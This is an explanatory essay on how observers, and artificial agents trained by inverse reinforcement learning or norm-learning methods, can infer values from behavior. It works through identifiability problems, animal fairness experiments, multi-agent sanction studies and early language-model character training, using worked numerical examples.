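In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. One of them is always a reward of zero for everything, since every action is then equally good. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by as much as possible, though this function is not necessarily the right one.

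Suppose a squirrel finds a nut in autumn. It can eat the nut at once or bury it, and in winter it can dig the nut up or leave it in the ground. The table gives the rewards of two squirrels, both with γ = ½.

| | Eats the nut at once | Buries it | Digs it up in winter | Leaves it in the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Squirrel 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | −10 |

Squirrel 1 buries the nut to eat it in winter. Squirrel 2 enjoys burying, gets nothing out of the winter meal, and hates to leave a nut behind. Burying the nut and digging it up is worth 0 + (½ × 10) = 5 to squirrel 1 and 5 + (½ × 0) = 5 to squirrel 2. Eating it at once is worth 4 to each, and burying it and leaving it there is worth 0 to each. The squirrels will therefore behave identically, even if they make mistakes according to the Boltzmann formula.

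*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the general reason why behavior may not show whether an agent values something for itself or for what it leads to. Raising the reward for one step and lowering it for the next to compensate doesn't change which policy is best.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity matters little as long as the behavioral model is right and nothing changes. Under the Boltzmann model, all the reward functions that fit an agent's behavior rank every possible policy in the same order. If the agent instead always takes the best action, the reward functions that fit its behavior all have the same best policies but may rank worse policies differently.

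The squirrels behave differently when jays steal half of all buried nuts. For squirrel 1, burying is then worth ½ × ½ × 10 = 2.5, so it eats the nut at once. Squirrel 2 still gets 5 for burying, and it keeps burying nuts if finding an empty hole doesn't bother it. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who has seen behavior in only one environment can't rule out this kind of difference in another, even if the new environment is only slightly different.

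Observers often infer preferences in order to predict behavior in new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car buyers that economists used to predict the effects of cutting a tax on new cars. The tax had varied little in the past, so the prediction had to rest partly on assumptions about what buyers care about.

### A kind rat or a confused one

An observer may also not know how well an agent pursues its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function paired with a "planner", which turns rewards into behavior and includes all of the agent's skills, biases and mistakes.

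A rat that frees its trapped cagemate may want the cagemate out and know how to achieve that. Or it may want the cagemate to stay trapped but consistently do the opposite of what would serve its wishes. If the first rat has planner *p* and reward function *R*, the second has −*p* and −*R*, and the minus signs cancel out. Both rats do the same thing in every possible situation, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them in more situations.

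Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Changing the kind rat's program into the confused rat's requires adding little more than two minus signs, so neither explanation is much simpler than the other.

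Some empty explanations are simpler than either. The rat might want nothing and open doors automatically. Or it might get a reward of 1 for whatever it does in each situation and 0 for anything else. A program that encodes one of these explanations needs little more than a description of the rat's behavior, which any explanation has to reproduce anyway.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation of human behavior needs a longer program than the empty explanations do, because it has to include the size of every bias. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about program length is a conjecture, but if it is right, an observer who prefers simple explanations would favor the empty ones.

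The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that in any reasonable language, operations like adding a minus sign take little code. They also found that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

Natural selection would not favor the kind rat over the confused one, because selection acts on what animals do, and both rats behave in exactly the same way.

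People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. Researchers who say that a rat wants its cagemate free also rely on such assumptions, including one that few would dispute, that rats don't systematically defeat their own purposes.

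Looking inside an agent can help an observer work out what it values, but the observer still has to interpret what each part does. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which it was, provided that a variable named "card estimate" really estimated the cards. Similarly, when researchers switched off part of a rat's brain and the rat stopped avoiding the harmful lever, they still had to interpret what that part had been doing.

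### When the behavioral model is slightly wrong

No simple model captures exactly how people or animals choose, so Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the model still let an observer infer what an agent values. Under the Boltzmann model, an observer who gets *k* wrong still ranks all policies correctly. An observer who is wrong about the agent's pattern of mistakes can still identify the best actions, as long as the agent takes them more often than any others. The assumption that the agent always acts optimally is much less robust, and Skalse and Abate found no error under which it reliably works.

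Even tiny errors about γ, or about what the agent's actions lead to, can be serious. A third squirrel might get 4 for eating the nut at once, 500 for burying it, −990 for digging it up and −1,000 for leaving it. With γ at ½, burying the nut and then digging it up is worth 500 − 495 = 5, so this squirrel behaves just like the other two. If γ rises to 0.51, the same plan is worth 5.1 to squirrel 1, which still buries nuts, but 500 − 504.9 = −4.9 to the third squirrel, which eats the nut at once.

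Those rewards fit the original behavior perfectly, so the observer would have to reject them based on what she already believes about squirrels. Skalse and Abate's results concern the worst case, and a typical error may do much less damage.

Small errors in measuring behavior can also mislead an observer, mainly when an agent is nearly indifferent. If a chimpanzee chose the generous option in 52 percent of a few hundred trials, its true rate could easily be 48 percent. The observer might then conclude that the chimpanzee cares slightly about its neighbor when it is slightly spiteful.

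Consistent biases are harder to handle than random mistakes. Most IRL methods assume that each step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion, but people and other animals seem to discount steeply at first and then more gradually. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. A reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its full amount.

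| | Buying | Exercising | Enjoying the benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before buying | −1 | −16 ÷ 2 = −8 | 30 ÷ 3 = 10 | 1 |
| After buying | already paid | −16 | 30 ÷ 2 = 15 | −1 |

Going home is worth 0, so the person buys the membership intending to exercise and then goes home. An observer using IRL's usual assumption about discounting might conclude that she likes owning memberships. Someone with the same rewards who foresaw that she would change her mind wouldn't buy one, and would look uninterested in fitness. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents that discount this way, IRL generally can't recover enough of the reward function to identify the best policy.

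### Watching a beginner

An observer who assumed the rats were already competent would have misunderstood those that didn't free their soaked cagemates until a researcher showed them how the door worked. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer while an agent is still learning. Their example is a system that recommends films to someone trying different genres to find out what she likes.

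Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. One, a "no-regret" learner, may start badly, but its average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks toward zero. An observer can do nearly as well by assuming that the learner's latest action is best. But they prove that no method can guarantee finding the learner's full reward function. For example, a monkey might try cucumber and grapes once each and then always take grapes. An observer would learn that it prefers grapes, but not whether it finds cucumber almost as good or disgusting.

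The other learner gradually comes to follow the Boltzmann formula, so it continues to choose worse options occasionally. If *k* is 1, a monkey that ends up taking grapes 88 percent of the time and cucumber 12 percent values grapes about 2 units more than cucumber. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows *k* and the sum of the rewards can estimate all of this learner's rewards from how often it takes each action. They conjecture that an observer could also predict the learner's choice probabilities with a similar guarantee.

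A perfect demonstrator can reveal less about its values than one that makes mistakes. But the mistakes are informative only if the observer knows how they depend on the demonstrator's values.

### The refusing monkey in numbers

Bayes's rule shows how much an observation should change an observer's mind. She multiplies the probability she gave each explanation beforehand by the probability of the observation if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probabilities in the following example are invented for illustration.

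A monkey refuses cucumber from a person while its partner gets a grape. The observer starts by giving a probability of one third to each of three explanations: disappointment with the food, disappointment with the person, and inequity aversion.

| What the observer sees | How likely each explanation made it (food, person, inequity) | Food disappointment | Social disappointment | Inequity aversion |
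|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Refusal while a partner gets a grape | Equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Refusal from a person, no partner present | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Acceptance from a machine, no partner present | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The original refusal doesn't help an observer choose among the three explanations because all three predict it equally well, and a thousand such refusals wouldn't help either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that draws on Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, makes the general point that two theories with the same predictions keep the same relative probability whatever an observer sees.

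A monkey's refusal of food without a partner is evidence against inequity aversion, which would give it no reason to refuse in that situation. The probability of inequity aversion stays above zero, because monkeys sometimes refuse food for other reasons. Three such refusals in a row would bring it below 1 percent, but only if they were independent. A monkey that wasn't hungry that day might refuse all three times for that reason alone.

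The last row depends heavily on the behavioral model. Suppose a monkey pays less attention to the food when a machine delivers it. A monkey disappointed with the food might then accept 90 percent of the time instead of 60 percent. The observer would learn nothing from the acceptance, and her probabilities would stay at 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. An observer who still assumed 60 percent would favor social disappointment without good reason.

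The observer also can't use Bayes's rule to support an explanation that isn't on the list. The observer could add the explanation that the monkey likes getting less than its partner but always picks what it likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that this explanation would fit every result as well as inequity aversion does, so only the observer's starting assumptions could make it less probable.

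### A dislike that never comes up

An observer can't work out some values from behavior because the experiment never tests them. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, β measures how much an individual dislikes having more than its partner, and it is multiplied by the size of that surplus. If a monkey always gets the same as its partner or less, the surplus is zero, so the β term is always zero. The monkey's choices are then equally likely whether β is 0 or 0.9, and they give the observer no reason to change her beliefs about β.

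An observer who shares Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β is never larger than α, the dislike of having less, could overlook this. If the monkey's choices showed that α was small, the observer would lower her estimate of β too. She could mistake the lower estimate for a finding about the monkey, when it came entirely from the assumption.

Giving the monkey the better food is necessary to measure β but may not be enough. Suppose it can accept a grape worth 3 while its partner gets cucumber worth 1. Accepting has a utility of 3 − 2β, which is more than 1 for any β below 1. If it refuses, it gets nothing while its partner still gets 1, so its utility is −α. A monkey that fits Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions would therefore always accept, whatever its β.

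A more informative experiment would let the monkey choose either 3 for itself and 1 for its partner, or 2 for each. The unequal option is worth 3 − 2β to the monkey and the equal one is worth 2, so it should choose the equal option if β is above ½. An experimenter could narrow the range further by changing the size of the equal shares. With 2.5 each, the monkey should choose the equal option if β is above ¼.

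### Changing the situation

An observer who saw the squirrels both with and without jays could tell squirrel 1 from squirrel 2. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that observing behavior under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change any choice. The proof applies to agents that get a bonus for varying their choices, and it assumes that the reward function stays the same throughout.

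Experimenters can remove the partner or replace the person with a machine themselves, choosing changes that should affect the behavior under one explanation but not another. However, a change can affect more than they intend, as when removing a bonobo's partner also hid which piece of food was going next door. Interventions can also only distinguish between explanations that someone has thought of. No set of environments would let experimenters distinguish the kind rat from the confused one.

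### Watching several agents

Several agents can supply the variation if they have the same values but live in different conditions. Rolland and colleagues worked out when two are enough. After watching one agent, an observer still lacks one number for each state, which represents how good the agent's prospects are from there. With two agents, the observer lacks two numbers per state. But the agents share a reward function, so the rewards inferred from each must match for every action in every state. This gives the observer a set of equations for the unknown numbers.

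With three states and three actions, there are six unknowns and nine equations. The observer can find the reward function up to a constant if exactly five of the equations are independent, meaning that none of the five follows from the others. If the two environments are too similar, fewer than five are independent. The test is also sensitive to small errors, so an observer who has only estimated how the environments work may get the wrong answer.

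The requirement of shared values seriously limits research on animals. If male and female chimpanzees differ in inequity aversion, for example, pooling their data would produce a reward function that describes neither sex.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents is enough when part of the world changes regardless of what the agents do. For example, if animals can't influence the weather or escape it, their choices can't show how much they like sunshine. A partner's grape is similar if it arrives whatever the monkey does. Suppose a monkey dislikes seeing its partner eat a grape by an amount *d*, regardless of what it has itself. Accepting cucumber is worth 1 − *d* and refusing it is worth 0 − *d*, so the monkey should accept however large *d* is. To measure *d*, the experimenter would have to let the monkey stop its partner from getting the grape, as the chimpanzees with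 the collapsing table could.

Observers can also reduce the ambiguity by considering fewer things an agent might care about. Fehr and Schmidt's formula has only two unknowns, α and β, whereas a general reward function needs a number for every outcome. Rolland and colleagues show that fewer unknowns make the reward function easier to identify. But if observers leave out the real reason for a behavior, they may attribute it to something else. For example, an observer who allowed only for inequality could mistake a monkey's disappointment for envy.

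### Asking

Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tested questioning on simulated players in the ultimatum game. Each player proposed how to divide 1,000 units. Its demand was a weighted average of the amount that best fit its own values, which combined wealth and fairness, and the amount it believed to be the norm. The player estimated the norm as the midpoint between the lowest demand it had seen rejected and the highest it had seen accepted.

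Different mixtures of values and norms can produce the same demand. Suppose one player always demands 600 because of its values and ignores the norm. Another would like 700 but thinks the norm is 500, because it has seen a demand for 450 accepted and one for 550 rejected. It gives its preference and the norm equal weight, so it also demands 600. If the observer now accepts, the second player raises its estimate of the norm to 575 and demands about 638 next time, while the first demands 600 again.

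Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' observer either probed the players in this way or asked them what they would have demanded if earlier replies had been different. Both methods reduced its uncertainty about the players' values. The hypothetical questions took fewer interactions, which would matter if each interaction took up a person's time.

These players answered truthfully and followed the same formula the observer used to interpret them. But people may not know why they act as they do, or may prefer not to say. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the values people report can depend on something as trivial as the order of the questions. An answer is therefore also a behavior, and the observer needs a model of how it relates to what the person cares about.

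## Can artificial agents pick up values by watching others?

Cavalcante Siebert's team wrote the formula that its simulated players followed, so it could check what the observer had learned against that formula. Nobody has such a formula for people, so researchers who train an artificial agent on human behavior need another way to tell whether it has learned the right values. They also have to decide which behavior to record and which features of the situation the agent's values can depend on.

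### Sharing onions

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to test whether IRL could pick up how generous a group of people is. Two chefs work in separate kitchens. Each puts three onions in a pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. The left chef has onions close to the stove, while the right chef has to walk much further for them. The left chef can put an onion on a "bridge" between the kitchens for the other to take, but this uses up time in a round that lasts only 60 seconds.

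The players were 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. They began on the left and didn't know that the other chef was a program. The program called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White players (p < 0.001).

People within each group differed from one another far more than the two group averages did. In an earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) note that gender, age, race and politics together explained only 8 percent of the variation in sharing. An agent that matched its group's average would therefore be a poor guide to how most of the group's members behave.

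The groups also differed in gender, with women making up 78 percent of the White participants but 52 percent of the Latino ones. Men shared more than women, and this difference was about twice as large as the one between the groups. Latino participants still shared more after the researchers accounted for gender, but the agents learned from each group's unadjusted behavior, so part of what the "White" agent learned may have come from watching mostly women.

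In the second round, the participants moved to the right-hand kitchen. Half had a partner that put onions on the bridge for them, and half had a partner that never did. When they returned to the left for the third round, those who had received help roughly doubled their sharing, while the others shared about as much as before. The difference between the ethnic groups was statistically significant only in the first round. If a minute with a generous partner can change how much people share, their first-round behavior may reflect both how much they cared about a stranger and what they expected from one.

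### From trips to rewards

The researchers trained the agents on the first round only. They cut the recordings into 2,958 trips, each beginning when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 trips, or 16 percent, ended at the bridge. They described each moment of a trip with 18 numbers, such as the chef's position relative to the stove, whether there was an onion on the bridge, and whether the other chef was holding one. A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward.

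The training program started with a guess at the reward function, and a simulated chef learned by trial and error to collect as much of that reward as possible. The program then compared how often the simulated chef and the participants had been in each situation, and adjusted the rewards to shrink the difference. For example, if participants went to the bridge more often than the simulated chef did, the program raised the rewards for situations near the bridge. The program repeated this process many times.

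Oliveira's team trained one agent on the Latino participants' trips and one on the White participants'. For comparison, it trained a third only on trips that ended at the bridge and a fourth only on trips that ended at the pot. To measure generosity, it divided the average reward along a sharing trip by the average reward along a cooking trip. The ratio was highest for the agent trained on bridge trips, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the agent trained on pot trips. Both groups' agents assigned a high value to onions in the pot, but the Latino-trained agent assigned more value to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding one.

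The researchers then moved the onions, counters and starting positions to make six new kitchens. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino-trained agent had the higher ratio in all six without further training, though simply copying the participants' movements would have failed in these kitchens.

### Altruism or a liking for onions on a bridge?

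All six kitchens still had a bridge, so an agent that just liked to see onions on it would have passed. The researchers used a game about money as a more demanding test. At each step, the agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents' expenses averaged 1.2 units a step. The agent's income averaged about 1.25 units a step, just enough to live on, while the poorer agent's averaged about 0.25. The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one.

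This game has no onions, so the researchers translated the learned rewards by hand. "The other chef has an onion" became "the other agent has money" and kept its value, which was 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 for the White-trained one. "Onions in the pot" became "I have money", worth 1 to both agents. The researchers also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money.

The donations follow almost directly from these numbers. When the other agent has nothing, a gift that leaves that agent with some money adds 0.27 per step to the Latino-trained agent's reward and 0.08 to the White-trained agent's. Either giver loses 2 if it runs out of money itself, counting the lost reward and the penalty. Each agent should therefore give mainly when it has savings to spare and the other has none, and both tended to do that.

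The researchers left out the value of an onion on the bridge, which has no obvious counterpart in the money game. If the agent had cared only about that, it would have had no reason to donate. By choosing which reward to carry over, the researchers already assumed that the agent had learned something like altruism. People never played the money game, so nobody knows whether Latino participants would have donated more than White ones. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, and say a mismatch would mean the agents were "culturally misaligned."

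Changes to the original kitchens would be a better test. The table gives what an agent should do with each of three possible motives.

| Change to the game | It likes onions on the bridge | It likes the other chef to have onions | It wants the other chef to deliver soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is in the other kitchen | Puts onions on the bridge | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| The other chef's stove is broken | Puts onions on the bridge | Puts onions on the bridge | Doesn't |
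| The other chef needs a bowl, not an onion | Sends an onion | Sends an onion | Sends a bowl |

The change in the first row is the same as the empty-cage control in the chimpanzee food tests. The agents could not have had the motive in the last column, because none of the 18 numbers described the other chef's soups or score. Even if people shared because they wanted the other chef to do well, the reward function could not represent that wish. The recorded trips also ended when the onion touched the bridge, before the other chef could pick it up.

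The participants' motives are uncertain too. They may have wanted to help, to stop the calls for help, or to use a bridge that the game had obviously provided for a purpose. They received a flat two dollars, so sharing reduced their points but not their pay.

In a University of Washington news report, Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, compares the method to the way children learn and says that their values are more "caught" than "taught." But a child who watches her father share his lunch also sees the other person eat it, and the trips left that part out. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, expects the method to scale with more data from more cultures. More data of the same kind would give better estimates of the rewards for onions, but someone would still have to add the other chef's soup to the agent's list of possible rewards.

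### Several values at once

People usually care about more than one thing, so an observer also has to work out how they trade their values off. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a program that first uses comparisons, such as which of two routes is more sustainable and by how much, to learn what each value means. It then uses IRL to estimate how much weight each person gives to each value.

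In their example, a short drive through a city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a slightly slower highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability values the city route at (2 × −1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway at (2 × −2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the highway even though efficiency matters more to her. An observer who saw just this choice could conclude only that she gives efficiency less than 2⅔ times the weight of sustainability.

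The researchers tested the program on simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. The drivers differed in how much weight they gave to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned to choose the same routes as the drivers, but it sometimes got their weights wrong. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, and the program estimated about 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45. Cars used less fuel on fast roads, so both sets of weights led to the same routes.

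When the program compared random pairs of routes, including bad ones, its choice matched this driver's 95 percent of the time. It would probably do worse if new engines used the least fuel at low speeds, because sustainability and efficiency would then favor different roads. In a simulation of firefighters, where the values were less closely linked, the program recovered the weights to within 0.002.

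These simulated agents always acted on their values, and they all meant the same thing by each one. The method also assumes that nobody prefers less of a value, which rules out spite. And it learns only partly from behavior, because someone has to list the relevant values in advance and then make thousands of comparisons (7,000 for the roads and 10,000 for the firefighters). Making those comparisons requires already knowing what "sustainable" means.

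### Learning from punishment

An agent can learn little about what other people will tolerate by watching a driver's choices. It might learn this from sanctions, which are reactions that reward or punish its behavior.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), groups of eight agents foraged for 24 kinds of berries, with each berry worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point from each berry. The delay was so long that agents learning on their own never worked out which kind was poisonous.

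In a second version, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different color, and any agent that hit a marked eater with a "punishing beam" gained 15 points while the eater lost 35. An agent that hit an unmarked one lost 20. The agents became good at punishing before they began to avoid the berry.

Köster and colleagues compare this to a tradition among some Latin American groups of adding ash to maize as it cooks. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents a potentially fatal disease, but the cooks generally can't explain why they add it. A norm can pass on useful information to people who follow it without understanding it.

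A third version added a taboo on a harmless berry. The agents then avoided the poisonous berry better than before, apparently because the pointless rule gave them more practice at punishing and being punished. The group's total score was higher only in the middle stages of training, partly because even a correctly aimed punishment lowered that score by a net 20 points.

These agents learned to obey both taboos without learning that one of the berries was bad for them. They would presumably have gone back to eating both berries if the punishment had stopped. They didn't have to work out the rules, since the game marked the offenders. They also earned 15 points for each marked agent they hit, so they had a selfish reason to punish, as male cleaner fish do.

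In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues let the rules emerge from the agents' own behavior. Agents could plant red, green or blue berries, and each color grew faster the more of it there was, so a group did best if everyone planted the same color. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. An agent's own color showed which berry color it had last planted, or that it had been eating without planting.

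The agents had access to a public record of who had punished whom and in what situation, and each learned from it to predict what the group would punish. An agent received a built-in bonus for punishing when it predicted that the group would, and a penalty twice as large for punishing at other times.

Groups of these agents were better at settling on one color than ordinary learning agents, and they earned more. But some groups settled on blue, which was nobody's favorite. If the agents happened to plant a lot of blue early on and punish those that planted nothing, they learned that the group approved of blue, and the bonus reinforced the pattern.

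If a favorite berry is worth 2 and any other is worth 1, the average value of a berry to the group is 1.5 in a red field and 1 in a blue field. Half the agents would gain from switching from blue to red, and the rest would do as well as before. But an agent that started planting red on its own would risk punishment.

Partway through training, the researchers also had to stop the agents from updating their predictions. When they didn't, the groups' gains soon faded, possibly because once punishment had eliminated a behavior, the record no longer contained examples of it and the agents forgot it was forbidden.

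### Learning from what others don't do

Agents can learn norms even where nobody gets punished, by noticing when others pass up something they would normally want. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that assume everyone pursues their own interests while following the same norms.

Suppose an agent walks past an apple on another agent's land without taking it. If it would leave the apple 20 percent of the time when taking it was allowed and 90 percent of the time when it was forbidden, this observation favors a rule against taking it by 4.5 to 1. Three independent observations like this favor such a rule by about 91 to 1.

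In one experiment, a new agent watched three others that followed five norms, including one against taking apples from another's land and one that required some agents to clean a river when it got dirty. The new agent considered 68 possible norms. After 300 steps, it had learned 83 percent of the real ones on average, whereas methods based on trial and error can take millions of steps. But only 32 percent of the norms it inferred were real, so it ended up with roughly four real norms and nine false ones.

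For example, the newcomer sometimes concluded that moving around was forbidden when more than 55 percent of the river was dirty. It had never seen anyone do this because the others kept the river cleaner than that. Some of its other false beliefs overlapped with real norms, as when it learned the right rule with the wrong threshold. It also tended to miss a real norm requiring a farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and the newcomer often took the farmer's failures to pay as a sign that there was no such rule.

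Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced old agents with new ones to see whether norms would survive. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duties died out even when agents lived for 600. New agents had fewer chances to see others perform a duty, and agents that were unsure of the norms often gave up partway through one, which made duties still harder to learn.

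Three agents that started with no norms invented some, because each tried following rules it thought might exist and the others took this as evidence that the rules did exist. Many of the resulting norms had no purpose. Schmidt's three-year-olds also learned a norm that nobody held, but these agents turned their mistakes into real norms by acting on them.

| Experiment | What the designers supplied | What the agents learned |
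|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | The taboos, marks on offenders and a reward for punishing them | To punish offenders and avoid taboo berries |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | A public record of punishments and a bonus for punishing as the group does | What the group punishes |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | A list of possible norms and a motive to follow those that seem real | Which norms seem to exist |

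In each experiment, the designers gave the agents a reason to punish or comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that motivation is less of a problem for machines than for people, since designers can often give machines a motive to follow norms. But a machine with a motive to follow whatever norms it finds will follow bad ones too, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that such a motive helps keep inefficient and even harmful norms in place.

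### Building concern in

Designers could give an agent some concern for others, either in place of a wish to fit in or alongside it. Sarma and Hay look for a starting point in what mammals have in common. They draw on Panksepp and Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend largely on old regions deep in the brain, whereas species differ more in the outer layer, the cortex. Sarma and Hay imagine an AI system that starts from this mammalian core and refines its picture of human values by studying literature, films and the news.

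Such a core could serve as an assumption about people, so that a household robot would expect a family to grieve for its dog, or as the robot's own motives, so that the robot itself would care about the dog. Sarma and Hay mostly describe the first use, but they also write of combining mammalian values with an AI's thinking, which sounds more like the second. The difference matters because a good description of people would include rage, which few designers would want to give to a robot.

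Care is also selective. Mammals direct it mainly at their offspring and other loved ones, and the rats that freed trapped companions seldom freed strangers of an unfamiliar strain. A designer who copied this kind of care might get a machine that cared only about its owners.

Other researchers propose studying the processes in the human brain that produce concern for others and building improved versions of them into AI systems. They point out that many plans for making AI safe rely on a person to judge what the system does, and that we wouldn't want that person to be a psychopath. If we knew what makes other people more trustworthy, we could try to build it into AI. They also argue that the core of human kindness may be fairly simple, because young children and chimpanzees help others without decades of social experience. The evidence from chimpanzees is weaker than this argument suggests,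 since they helped in some experiments and seemed indifferent in others.

Designers can also write a social motive directly into the reward function. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues reported that inequity aversion improved cooperation among artificial agents in games where short-term self-interest conflicts with the group's long-term good.

A designer can make an agent dislike being ahead of its partner by using Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which subtracts β points from the agent's reward for each point of its lead. Suppose the agent can eat apples while its partner cleans a river, which earns the agent 10 points and its partner 2. If they share the cleaning, each gets 6. A selfish agent would leave the cleaning to its partner. With the formula, eating alone is worth 10 − 8β to the agent, so it will share the cleaning when β is above ½. The designer can set β to 0.6 without inferring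 it from anyone's behavior.

However, the agent needs access to its partner's score. Vinitsky and colleagues list Hughes's method among those that require agents to have access to one another's rewards. Companies may want to keep that information private, and people cannot broadcast how rewarding they find something. An agent working with people would have to infer it from their behavior, which brings back the problem that a built-in motive seemed to avoid.

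### What simple motives can't settle

Critics doubt that motives this simple could handle hard moral cases. An agent that only wanted to relieve distress would stop a nurse from vaccinating a crying child. One that disliked getting more than its partner would treat a partner who had been ill the same as one who had been lazy, because it would consider only their scores. The critics add that we want people to oversee AI because they can cope with situations nobody foresaw, which takes much more than general goodwill.

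Supporters reply that a built-in motive is only a starting point. A child who is upset by another's crying can learn that the injection will protect him, and she will still care about him afterward. People can also notice when their sympathy is misleading them, and supporters consider this ability to criticize one's own values perhaps the most important thing to copy. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the proposal much less simple, because nobody has a formula for self-criticism as short as Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion.

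It may also be hard to copy only the good parts. Someone who loves her neighbor will probably hate the person who kills him, and the love and the hatred may come from the same process.

Another objection is that human kindness may depend on people having roughly equal power. People are often much less kind to animals, which can't retaliate. Supporters note that more intelligent people are about as kind as others, and infer that kindness could survive an increase in a machine's intelligence. But a machine might surpass people in intelligence by far more than people differ from each other, and intelligence isn't the same as power. A more direct test would train agents with very unequal computing power and see whether the strong ones remained considerate of the weak.

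Even a simple motive, such as caring about one another's rewards as well as about fitting in, might have helped the agents that settled on blue berries. It would have given them a reason to abandon blue, since either of the other colors would have made half the group better off and nobody worse off. But it would not have been enough to decide between red and green.

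## What do stated rules add to examples?

People choosing between red and green berries could have discussed the choice. The agents in that game could not, and neither can animals. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text full of such discussion. That text describes people keeping and breaking promises, but also includes advice columns, sermons, court judgments and quarrels over whether someone should have kept a promise. Even plain accounts of conduct often contain a judgment, because the writer has to choose between words like "took" and "stole".

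Language models, like children, can't show what a learner could pick up without words. But researchers can train copies of one model on the same conduct, some with an explanation and some without, and compare the results. They can't do that with a child, who has only one upbringing.

### From examples to written principles

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a lot of text. According to *assistant axis*, a research summary from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, this teaches the model to simulate almost every kind of character, including heroes, villains and philosophers. Further training then selects one character, the Assistant, to talk to users. Anthropic says that even the people shaping the Assistant don't fully know who it is.

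Developers can do the further training with examples alone, either by giving the model good answers to imitate or by having people compare pairs of answers and rewarding the model for producing the kind they prefer. The second method resembles inferring values from choices, because the raters pick an answer without saying why. It is also harder to use for honesty, since a rater who doesn't know the right answer can't tell a truthful reply from a confident guess. According to RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic set out in 2021 to make its assistant helpful, honest and harmless, but in 2022 it used human preferences to train only for helpfulness and harmlessness. The company's researchers thought other techniques might work better for honesty.

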